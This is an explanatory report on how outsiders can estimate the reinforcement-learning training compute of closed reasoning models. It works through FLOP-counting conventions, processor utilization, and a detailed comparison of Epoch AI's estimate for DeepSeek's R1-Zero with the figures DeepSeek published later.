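# Estimating the reinforcement-learning compute of closed reasoning models from published training recipes

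## Reasoning models and the compute their developers do not disclose

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI released an early version of o1, which made the category famous, in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a detailed account of its training.

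Outsiders who want to compare AI models, or forecast what the next ones will cost, usually start from training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. For models older than o1, they could get a decent estimate from the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. For reasoning models, they must also add the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), about which OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have offered only relative claims or hints.

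### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain V3, the model on which it later built R1. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the model processes far less text. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the largest supervised set holds about 800,000 examples averaging some 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Even after three passes over this set, the model has processed less than a thousandth as many tokens as in pretraining.

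In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has no reference answer to copy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the scores are used to update the model before it writes the next batch. For reasoning models, the scorer is often a program that matches a final answer in mathematics or runs tests on code. Quick checking is important. In a 2025 primer on reasoning models, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, contrasts mathematical proofs, which software can check automatically and in bulk, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where a single attempt can take minutes.

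Developers do not always keep to this order. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by running RL directly on the base model, with no supervised stage, because it hypothesized that human-written solutions would narrow what the model tried. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, ran RL, fine-tuned again on the 800,000, and ran RL a second time. So a model can have two RL stages with fine-tuning between them.

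### One step on one question

Suppose the answer to a competition problem is 204. Under DeepSeek's settings, the model writes 16 rollouts, each a complete attempt of up to 32,768 tokens for most of the training. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens with some randomness. Say four end in 204 and twelve in something else. A program compares each final answer with the reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (This example leaves out the reward DeepSeek also gives R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the right tags.) Nobody grades the steps in between, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) stress in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the same work, that the reward for reasoning places no constraint on the reasoning process itself.

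DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turns each score into an "advantage" by comparing it with the scores of the other rollouts for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With four of the sixteen rollouts correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, so that the tokens in the correct rollouts become more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. To keep training stable, the objective stops rewarding changes in those probabilities beyond a set limit and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek uses 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, in each update and repeats this thousands of times.

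If all 16 rollouts for a question are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about correctness from that question, though generating the tokens takes just as much compute. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of RL compute and get quite different amounts of learning, depending on how well they matched the problems to the model.

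The choice of algorithm also affects how much compute training uses. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer. The critic is usually about as large as the model in training, and Besta and colleagues note that it doubles the compute of the update stage. GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead. If an outsider doesn't know which of the two a closed developer uses, their estimate carries this uncertainty in addition to any uncertainty about token counts.

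### The six-FLOP rule

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second.

When a model processes one token, it uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Besta and colleagues put its cost at about twice that of the forward pass, which adds another 4. Hence the rule:

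pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The rule counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through only a small part of the network. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3e24 FLOP (33 followed by 23 zeros), usually rounded to 3e24. Using all 671 billion parameters would inflate the estimate eighteenfold. The rule is also rough in other ways, such as omitting the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model has in view.

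Developers more often report GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, whether or not anyone keeps it busy. Converting to FLOP takes two more numbers, the processor's peak speed and its utilization, meaning the share of that peak a run achieves:

FLOP ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

In a 2025 analysis of how far reasoning training can scale, Epoch AI gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 processor as about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. It puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 40 percent. At 30 percent utilization, one H100-hour of 16-bit arithmetic comes to about 1.1e18 FLOP.

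DeepSeek published both kinds of figure for V3, so the method can be checked against it. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by that time gives about 3.4e14 FLOP per second for each processor. If the H800's 16-bit peak equals the H100's, utilization was 34 percent, well within Epoch's range. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and utilization measured against the 8-bit peak was only 17 percent. Someone who knew only the GPU-hours could be wrong by a factor of two if they chose the wrong peak.

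Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP is even less reliable for RL. Pretraining can process long stretches of existing text in parallel, but RL rollouts must be generated one token at a time, which tends to take up most of the wall-clock time. Epoch AI warns that utilization in RL could differ from the pretraining range. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute can therefore depend on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP, so a ratio reported without its unit is hard to use.

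### Why one product used to be enough

V3 also shows why people were content with the six-FLOP rule for so long. DeepSeek's budget for it has three lines:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training (supervised fine-tuning and RL) | 5,000 | 0.2% |

An estimate that left out all compute after pretraining would have missed less than 5% of the total, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimation rule.

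V3 came out three months after o1, but its budget is of an older type. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability by distillation, which meant training it on the outputs of a model from the R1 series. The 5,000 hours almost certainly do not include the RL that produced that teacher model.

With o1, OpenAI changed the purpose of the last training stage, reinforcement learning (RL). Its September 2024 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)" and with more time spent thinking during use. Developers could now expect better performance from putting more compute into RL, much as they had with pretraining for years.

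R1 then showed outsiders what such a stage could do. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems R1-Zero solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 percent at the start of RL to 77.9 percent by the end. The pretraining had not changed, so the six-FLOP rule gives the same 3.3e24 FLOP for both versions. That total leaves out something important, even if the RL that separates the two versions was cheap. RL was fairly cheap early on. Epoch AI cites an outside estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL stage, against the tens of millions that leading developers often spent on pretraining one model.

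### The missing numbers

R1 and o1 scored almost the same on AIME (79.8 and 79.2 percent), but this does not establish that they were trained with similar amounts of RL. Estimating o1's RL compute would require its active parameter count, the number of rollouts in training and their average length, which together determine most of the compute. It could also be estimated from GPU-hours and an assumed utilization. OpenAI has not published GPU-hours or any of the other three figures for o1. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, calls the company "characteristically quiet about the details".

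Model size is the oldest of these gaps. When DeepSeek compared R1 with its rivals, it listed 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters for its own models and put dashes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and OpenAI's two o1 models. Epoch AI guesses that o1 is larger than R1 because it costs much more to run, but cannot tell by how much. The other gaps are new with RL. One is rollout length, which is hard to estimate because R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, so neither a length limit nor a sample from the finished model gives the average over the run.

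### Three quantities under one name

Even with those numbers, people could still misunderstand each other, because "the compute used for reasoning" can refer to at least three quantities.

The narrowest definition of RL compute covers the final RL run, which includes the generation, scoring and updating that produced the weights the developer released. If RL had two stages, as with R1, both count.

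Besides RL, post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, generating the data for it, and training any reward models, which score answers that no program can check. DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1, one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts. R1-Zero's RL is a borderline part of R1's post-training. It did not update R1's weights, but DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions, had them rewritten, and used them as R1's first fine-tuning examples, so R1 would not exist in its published form without that RL. Developers also differ in how much they use RL and how much they fine-tune on another model's outputs, so Epoch AI finds it ambiguous what should count as "reasoning training".

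Research compute is a broader category still, which includes failed runs, small trials, and comparisons of one reward or data mix with another. Before training R1, DeepSeek tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 processors, and its table of R1's training costs does not list those trials. Its V3 budget likewise excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (an ablation removes one ingredient to see what it contributed). Epoch AI thinks the full cost of developing a reasoning model might be far greater than that of the main run, and notes that even the relatively open developers have not published research costs.

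The quantities are easy to mix up because developers rarely specify in public which one they mean. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the company includes when it compares the training compute of two reasoning models. From here on, "RL compute" without a label means the compute used in the final RL run.

The evidence on closed models is mostly indirect. Some developers publish recipes or GPU-hours, which let anyone work out the RL compute of those particular models. Closed developers make relative claims, such as OpenAI's that o3 took ten times the training compute of o1, or xAI's comparisons for Grok 4, and their executives occasionally mention spending. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Converting a relative claim into an absolute figure requires an anchor, which is a model whose RL compute is known. For o1, the usual candidate is R1.

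## How the compute of a reinforcement-learning run is counted

To use R1 or another open model as an anchor, one first has to turn its training recipe into FLOP. Two multiplications give a first estimate. The first yields the number of tokens the model wrote during RL:

tokens = steps × rollouts per step × mean rollout length

A step is one round of generating, scoring and updating. The second turns those tokens into arithmetic:

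RL compute in FLOP ≈ coefficient × active parameters × tokens

This has the same form as the pretraining rule, where the coefficient is 6. For RL it is usually 8 or 10.

The mean answer length is the easiest input to get wrong. In the mathematics, coding and judge-scored tasks that *RollPacker* (2025) covers, three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. The mean therefore can't have been much above 5,000, and using the longest length instead would have overestimated the compute at least threefold.

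### Where the coefficient comes from

Generating each new token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter. For the update, the training software runs the finished rollout through the model again, forward and backward, which takes another 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, as in pretraining. Generation and the update together take 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

This count includes two forward passes over the same tokens because the processors run both. Developers usually generate rollouts with software built for speed and train with separate software, which has to repeat the forward pass to produce and keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this reason for counting 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates itself. Solutions that another model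 wrote in advance count for only 6 per token, since they don't have to be generated during the run.

Some recipes penalize drift from an earlier copy of the model, known as the reference model. Getting that copy's probability for each token takes one more forward pass, which brings the coefficient to 10.

Published conventions mostly agree on these parts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, write the coefficient as 8 + 2γ, where γ is 1 if the recipe has a reference model and 0 if it doesn't. To divide a fixed compute budget between RL and further training on text, they divide this coefficient by 6, which means one RL token takes as much compute as 4/3 of an ordinary training token, or 5/3 with a reference model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*,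 trained small models on chess and reached the same totals by adding 2 for generation, 2 for the reference model and 6 for the update.

A simpler convention keeps the factor of 6 used for pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts the compute of each step as 6 × parameters × tokens, with no term for generation. This omission has little effect on comparisons between similar RL runs, because it lowers every total by the same fraction. However, it makes the ratio of RL to pretraining compute 25 percent too low, or 40 percent if the run also used a reference model.

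The methods also differ slightly in how they count prompt tokens. Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues multiply the whole coefficient by the total number of prompt and answer tokens. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts only answer tokens for generation, but prompt and answer tokens for the update. The difference is negligible for a short mathematics question with a 12,000-token answer.

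### A worked example

Take an invented run of 1,000 steps, each with 4,096 rollouts averaging 12,000 tokens, on a model with 32 billion active parameters. The model writes 1,000 × 4,096 × 12,000 tokens, or 4.9e10. Multiplying by the parameters gives 1.57e21, and the coefficient does the rest:

| What the count includes | Coefficient | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Update only | 6 | 9.4e21 |
| Generation and update | 8 | 1.26e22 |
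| Generation, reference model and update | 10 | 1.57e22 |

The choice of counting convention changes the estimate by at most a factor of 1.7, which is small compared with the uncertainty about a closed model's size and token count.

Converting to GPU-hours introduces a wider spread. A GPU with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second performs 3.6e17 FLOP in an hour at 10 percent utilization and three times as much at 30 percent. The run with coefficient 8 therefore takes about 35,000 GPU-hours at 10 percent utilization and 12,000 at 30 percent. With a reference model, it takes about 44,000 and 15,000.

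### Arithmetic outside the formula

Like the six-FLOP rule, the formula leaves out attention, the model's comparison of each token with the earlier ones in view. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text:

training FLOP per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × context length

The paper's model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 7.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. With 8,192 tokens of context, attention adds 29 percent to the parameter term. With 32,768 tokens it would add 114 percent, so the usual formula would leave out more than half of the arithmetic. These percentages are somewhat high because they assume that every token attends to the full context. A token attends only to those before it, so the formula that Besta and colleagues use counts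 half as much attention, which would add 14 and 57 percent. The percentage also falls as models get larger, because widening a model increases its parameter count faster than its attention compute.

This omission lowers the pretraining estimate much less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2 percent of pretraining FLOP, in a setup where tokens attend only within their own document. An estimate that leaves out attention for both stages therefore tends to understate RL compute relative to pretraining compute.

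Discarded rollouts are another gap. Some developers throw away the uninformative groups, in which all rollouts are right or all are wrong, and generate more until the batch is full, a technique called dynamic sampling. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) handles this by counting the two stages separately:

RL compute = 2 × parameters × sampled tokens + 6 × parameters × tokens in the update

If the 4,096 rollouts in the example are the ones kept, and the developer discarded another 4,096, generation takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each kept token and the total is 1.57e22 FLOP. If the developer generated 4,096 rollouts and discarded half of them, the total is 7.9e21 FLOP. When it is unclear which number a recipe gives, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, which is more than the uncertainty from the choice between coefficients.

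In agent training, where the model acts over several turns and reads the results, the numbers of sampled and updated tokens can differ much more. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a run on an 8-billion-parameter model in which generation made up 89 percent of the FLOP and the update 11 percent. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for the update, the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token in the update. These include text the model reads as well as text it writes, and an agent may reread the same history at every turn. Applying a coefficient of 8 to the updated tokens alone would miss most of the run's compute.

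Helper models add terms to the compute count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds a learned reward model's parameters to those of the trained model when it counts the compute for forward passes over rollouts. A reward model of equal size adds 2 to the coefficient. The critic in PPO adds more because it is also trained. If the critic, reward model and reference model are all as large as the trained model, the terms that Besta and colleagues list add up to 20 for PPO, compared with 8 for GRPO with a simple answer checker and no reference model. Reward models that grade individual reasoning steps may need many passes per rollout and can use even more compute.

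Scoring a model's outputs can take much longer than generating them and updating the model. In an extreme case, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.6-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas for hard mathematics problems in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*. To score each list of suggestions, a frozen 32.5-billion-parameter model attempted the problem 128 times with the suggestions as hints, then judged each attempt. With eight lists per problem, that came to 1,024 attempts and 1,024 judgments. In a typical step of 413 seconds, the attempts took about 300 seconds and the judging about 85, together over 90 percent of the time. Writing the suggestions took only 18 seconds, and updating the trained model took about 10.

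The formula would be nearly useless here. At the average lengths Labiad and colleagues give, a coefficient of 8 yields about 5e14 FLOP per problem for the trained model. The frozen model's attempts use about a hundred times as much, even excluding the judging. Few recipes have such a large imbalance, but an outsider who knows only the trained model's size and the number of rollouts cannot rule it out.

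Programming tasks often require a sandbox, an isolated environment for safely running code the model has written. Sandboxes run mostly on CPUs and add nothing to the model's FLOP, but they can add GPU-hours because the GPUs may be idle while a test or tool finishes.

### Why generation leaves processors underused

Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP under the coefficient of 8, but it takes a much larger share of the time. *RollPacker* reports that it takes about 70 percent of each step, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives nearly the same share. In *History Rhymes* (2025), with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84 percent of the time for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model.

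These shares give a rough estimate of overall utilization. The estimate assumes that the same processors handle generation and the update, that the update takes up the rest of each step, and that it runs at 30 percent utilization, as pretraining might. Utilization over the whole step is then 12 percent if generation takes 70 percent of the time, and below 4 percent if it takes 91 percent. The 10 percent in the worked example is therefore plausible for a simple system, and could be optimistic for one with very long answers.

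The main reason is the time it takes to read the parameters from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. To write one token, the processor has to read all the parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and perform 140 billion FLOP with them, or one FLOP per byte. Nvidia's A100 could perform 156 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so it reaches only 0.6 percent of its peak. In the update, all the tokens of a rollout already exist, so the processor can work on them in parallel and use each reading of the parameters for thousands of tokens.

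Generating many rollouts at once helps for the same reason. With 64 rollouts, each reading of the parameters serves 64 tokens, and the theoretical limit rises to about 41 percent of peak. Actual use is lower because each rollout also has its own cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the processor must read again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the answer, and reasoning models write long answers, so this affects them more than ordinary chatbots.

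Large batches also shrink during generation in a synchronous system, which waits for every rollout to finish before it updates the model. As the short answers finish, fewer rollouts share each reading of the parameters, and eventually some processors sit idle. In the runs that *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes, the system spent between 46 and 82 percent of generation time waiting for one last answer. *History Rhymes* gives an example in which the first processor to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase.

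Such figures describe the worst part of a step or the least busy processor, so the loss across a whole run is smaller. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) measured that loss directly for two tasks on several kinds of hardware. Idle processors accounted for 13 to 30 percent of all GPU-hours, and shrinking batches for another 2.5 to 10 percent. The loss was greatest when the model wrote database queries over several turns using tools. On one set of processors, 99 percent of those rollouts finished within 36 seconds, but the slowest took 157 seconds.

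Overall, these runs reached 57 to 83 percent of the best throughput Jacob and colleagues thought possible for the same work. Waiting for stragglers therefore slowed them by less than a factor of two. That best case still assumes generation limited by memory speed and is far below the processors' peak arithmetic speed, so even a perfectly scheduled RL run would probably have lower utilization than pretraining.

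Shen and colleagues provide enough detail for a check on an actual run. For their model with about 50 million parameters, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Each step had 2,048 rollouts of at most 3,072 tokens. Even if every rollout had reached the limit, the formula with a coefficient of 10 gives about 6e18 FLOP, or 1 percent of what the GPUs could have done in that time at peak speed. The model's tiny size could explain much of this low utilization. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), a model with 160 million parameters reached only 12 percent utilization in pretraining, while larger ones on the same processors reached about 50 percent. The 1 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a frontier model, but it shows how wrong an assumed 30 percent can be.

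### Asynchronous systems

Developers can avoid much of the waiting by using an asynchronous system, in which processors that finish their rollouts start on the next questions right away while others update the model. When the update is ready, the generating processors receive the new parameters and continue generating.

The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one they are used to train. Developers can limit how many versions behind a rollout may be, but Jacob and colleagues warn that training on stale rollouts can still make a run unstable. Their system, TIDE, recovers some of the lost time without using older parameters. It moves the last unfinished rollouts onto fewer processors, which keeps the batches larger, and the freed processors start computing the update from finished rollouts. The parameters change only after the last rollout finishes.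 This made training up to 1.36 times as fast and reached 77 to 97 percent of the best possible throughput.

This scheduling reduces GPU-hours but does not change the FLOP count. The model generates the same number of tokens, and the update processes them in the same way, so the worked example remains at 1.26e22 FLOP. If the model learns less from stale rollouts, the developer may need more steps, but the token count would include those. An outsider who applies an academic system's utilization figure to a company with better scheduling will therefore underestimate the FLOP, even if the GPU-hours are right.

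Published utilization figures for RL also need some care. *ThunderSync* (2026) reports utilization for only the processors doing the updates, leaving out the generating processors and their FLOP. Multiplying that percentage by the GPU-hours of the whole cluster would give a number with no clear meaning. Applying it to the updating processors alone correctly gives the update's FLOP, to which a third is added for generation if the coefficient is 8.

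### Two ratios for the same run

If both stages run on the same type of processor, the two versions of the RL-to-pretraining ratio are related by a simple rule:

ratio in GPU-hours = ratio in FLOP × pretraining utilization / RL utilization

Suppose the developer pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model from the example on 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 1.9e24 FLOP, so the RL run adds 0.66 percent in FLOP. At 30 percent utilization, pretraining used about 1.8 million GPU-hours. The RL run used 35,000 GPU-hours at 10 percent utilization, which adds 2 percent in GPU-hours. The second percentage is three times the first because the RL run had a third of the utilization.

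The gap isn't always threefold, because pretraining utilization varies too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an average of 18 percent, including the slow periods after restarts. *InfraRSI* (2026) reports that average utilization across four models rose from 17 to 30 percent after the system it describes had optimized the training software. The best models in *Neurograf v1* ran at about 50 percent. If pretraining runs at 50 percent and RL at 5, the RL-to-pretraining ratio is ten times as high in GPU-hours as in FLOP. With inefficient pretraining and a good asynchronous RL system, the two ratios could be almost equal.

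Shen and colleagues use FLOP to study how to divide compute between the stages, because running time also depends on each stage's software and hardware. They consider time the better measure of a run's cost. For a developer paying by the hour, the RL in the example costs 2 percent as much as pretraining but uses only 0.66 percent as much arithmetic.

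## DeepSeek-R1: an outside estimate and the figures published later

R1 is the usual reference point for estimates of closed models, and a rare case where an outsider estimated the RL compute before the developer published the relevant figures. In early 2025, Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, estimated that R1-Zero's RL training took 6.1e23 FLOP, or about $1 million. DeepSeek published the missing settings and the GPU-hours in *Nature* that September. By those figures, Epoch's estimate was about 50 times too high in FLOP but only about five times too high in dollars.

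### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch multiplied steps, rollouts per step and mean length, as in the general formula. From the graphs in DeepSeek's first paper on R1, it took about 8,000 steps and a mean length of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not state how many questions DeepSeek used per step or how many rollouts it sampled for each. Epoch borrowed both numbers, 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the earlier paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO. The rest is multiplication:

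rollouts = 8,000 × 1,024 × 64 ≈ 524 million

tokens = 524 million × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion

RL compute = 2.1 trillion × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6.2e23 FLOP

Epoch gives 6.1e23, and the small difference is probably rounding.

Epoch's coefficient of 8 is made up differently from the usual one. It counts 4 FLOP per parameter for generating a token, instead of 2, and another 4 for the backward pass. Epoch doubled the generation figure because V3's attention saves memory but needs more arithmetic during generation. It calculates that attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters once the text reaches some 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch left out the second forward pass and the reference model. Including them would raise the coefficient to about 12, so this part of the estimate was low if anything.

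Epoch estimated the cost of R1-Zero's RL by comparing it with V3's pretraining, which took about 3e24 FLOP and cost about $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The RL seemed to need a fifth as much compute, so at the same utilization it would cost about $1 million.

Epoch called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. It thought DeepSeek could well have used 512 questions per step instead of 1,024, which would halve the estimate. It also checked whether the run's duration and cost were plausible. Rollouts in the same step can run in parallel, but the steps must run one after another, so the run must generate at least 8,000 × 4,000 = 32 million tokens in sequence. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, this takes seven to eight days, which seemed reasonable. Generating 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million at DeepSeek's full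 V3 price of $1.10 per million tokens, or $600,000 at the discounted price of $0.30. The lower figure roughly matched the $1 million estimate once Epoch allowed for the updates.

Neither check could reveal an error in the batch size. The first doesn't depend on the number of rollouts per step. The second starts from the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate, so too large a batch size inflates both by the same factor.

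### The settings DeepSeek published

The *Nature* paper gives the missing numbers. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to peer reviewers. DeepSeek has since added the same settings to a revised version of its original paper, *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Setting for R1-Zero | Epoch's assumption | DeepSeek's figure |
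|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Rollouts in the whole run | 524 million | 5.3 million |

Epoch had suspected the right input, but it was off by a factor of 128 instead of 2. DeepSeek ran more steps than Epoch assumed, which offsets a little of this error and leaves Epoch's total rollout count about 98 times too high.

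Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them at random into 16 minibatches and trained on each once. Each minibatch therefore has 512 rollouts, the batch size for one step, and the run's 10,400 steps required 10,400 / 16 = 650 rounds of generation. A reader could mistakenly multiply 10,400 steps by 8,192 outputs and get 85 million rollouts, 16 times the actual number.

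The size of the dataset supports the lower count, though not perfectly. At 32 questions per step, the run used about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, which would be about four passes through the roughly 80,000 reasoning questions listed in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Epoch's assumption of 1,024 questions per step would have meant about 100 passes. Guo and colleagues report only 1.6, so R1-Zero's training set may have been larger than the one in the supplement.

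### The mean length and the new total

The *Nature* paper shows the mean length of R1-Zero's answers only in a graph. Epoch estimated from the earlier graph that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps and about 8,000 tokens near the end of that period. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the answers became much longer. The mean over all 10,400 steps is therefore probably above 4,000 tokens.

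R1's fine-tuning data provides some indirect evidence, because DeepSeek produced it with a model partway through R1's training. According to Guo and colleagues, the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the coding examples about 7,400. But DeepSeek kept only correct and readable answers, and the discarded ones may have had a different average length.

The table shows how the total depends on the mean length. The coefficient of 10 is more complete because R1-Zero's recipe includes a reference model, but 8 is easier to compare with Epoch's estimate.

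| Mean length in tokens | Total tokens | FLOP with coefficient 8 | FLOP with coefficient 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.1e10 | 6.3e21 | 7.9e21 |
| 6,000 | 3.2e10 | 9.5e21 | 1.2e22 |
| 8,000 | 4.3e10 | 1.3e22 | 1.6e22 |
| 12,000 | 6.4e10 | 1.9e22 | 2.4e22 |
| 16,000 | 8.5e10 | 2.5e22 | 3.2e22 |

At an average of 8,000 tokens and a coefficient of 8, the total is 1.3e22 FLOP, or 1/48 of Epoch's estimate. That average may be slightly high, because if the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens, the remaining 2,200 would have to average about 23,000. A coefficient of 12, which includes Epoch's extra attention arithmetic and all the forward passes, would raise the total at 8,000 tokens to 1.9e22 FLOP.

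Longer rollouts cannot explain Epoch's original estimate. Even if every rollout had reached the length limit, the model would have generated 2.1e11 tokens, and the total with a coefficient of 8 would be 6.3e22 FLOP, a tenth of that estimate.

### The borrowed batch size

The error seems to come from the phrase "training batch size" in *DeepSeekMath*, which reports a value of 1,024 with 64 outputs sampled for each question. Epoch read this as 1,024 questions, which gives 65,536 rollouts per step. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper uses the same phrase for the number of rollouts, since 32 questions with 16 rollouts each make "a training batch size of 512 per step". If *DeepSeekMath* followed the same convention, its 1,024 meant 16 questions with 64 rollouts each, though neither paper confirms this.

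With that reading and its other assumptions unchanged, Epoch would have estimated 9.7e21 FLOP, within 25 percent of the recomputed figure for 8,000 tokens. Some of this agreement would have been luck, because the borrowed batch would still have been twice the real one, while the assumed mean length and number of steps were too low.

Borrowing the number was risky even without the ambiguity, because DeepSeek had used those settings to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero has over five times as many active parameters, and its maximum answer length was 32 times as long at first and 64 times as long later. It would have generated 262 million tokens per step under Epoch's assumptions, compared with about 4 million under DeepSeek's published settings and a mean answer length of 8,000 tokens.

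When a recipe doesn't specify whether its batch size counts questions or rollouts, an outsider should calculate the compute both ways. For the settings Epoch borrowed, this would have given a range of about 1e22 to 6e23 FLOP, which is too wide to be very useful but contains the correct figure. The size of the training set, the number of passes through it or the GPU-hours may rule out one reading, as each of them does for R1-Zero.

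### GPU-hours and utilization

The supplement to the *Nature* paper also gives the cost of the run:

| Part of R1's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on "64*8" H800 processors for about 198 hours. That is 512 processors and about 101,000 GPU-hours. Some accounts dropped the multiplication sign. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train*, for example, reports 648 processors, which would give about 128,000 GPU-hours and doesn't match the table.

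The GPU-hours set a ceiling on the FLOP. In an analysis of developers' research spending, Epoch AI puts the H800's 16-bit peak at 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At full speed for the whole run, 512 processors could have performed

101,376 GPU-hours × 3,600 × 9.89e14 ≈ 3.6e23 FLOP

This ceiling is below the 6.1e23 Epoch had estimated for the same run. DeepSeek could have done some of the arithmetic in 8-bit, as it did for V3's pretraining, which would roughly double the ceiling. But to reach Epoch's estimate, the run would still have needed about 85 percent of the 8-bit peak, several times what V3's pretraining achieved.

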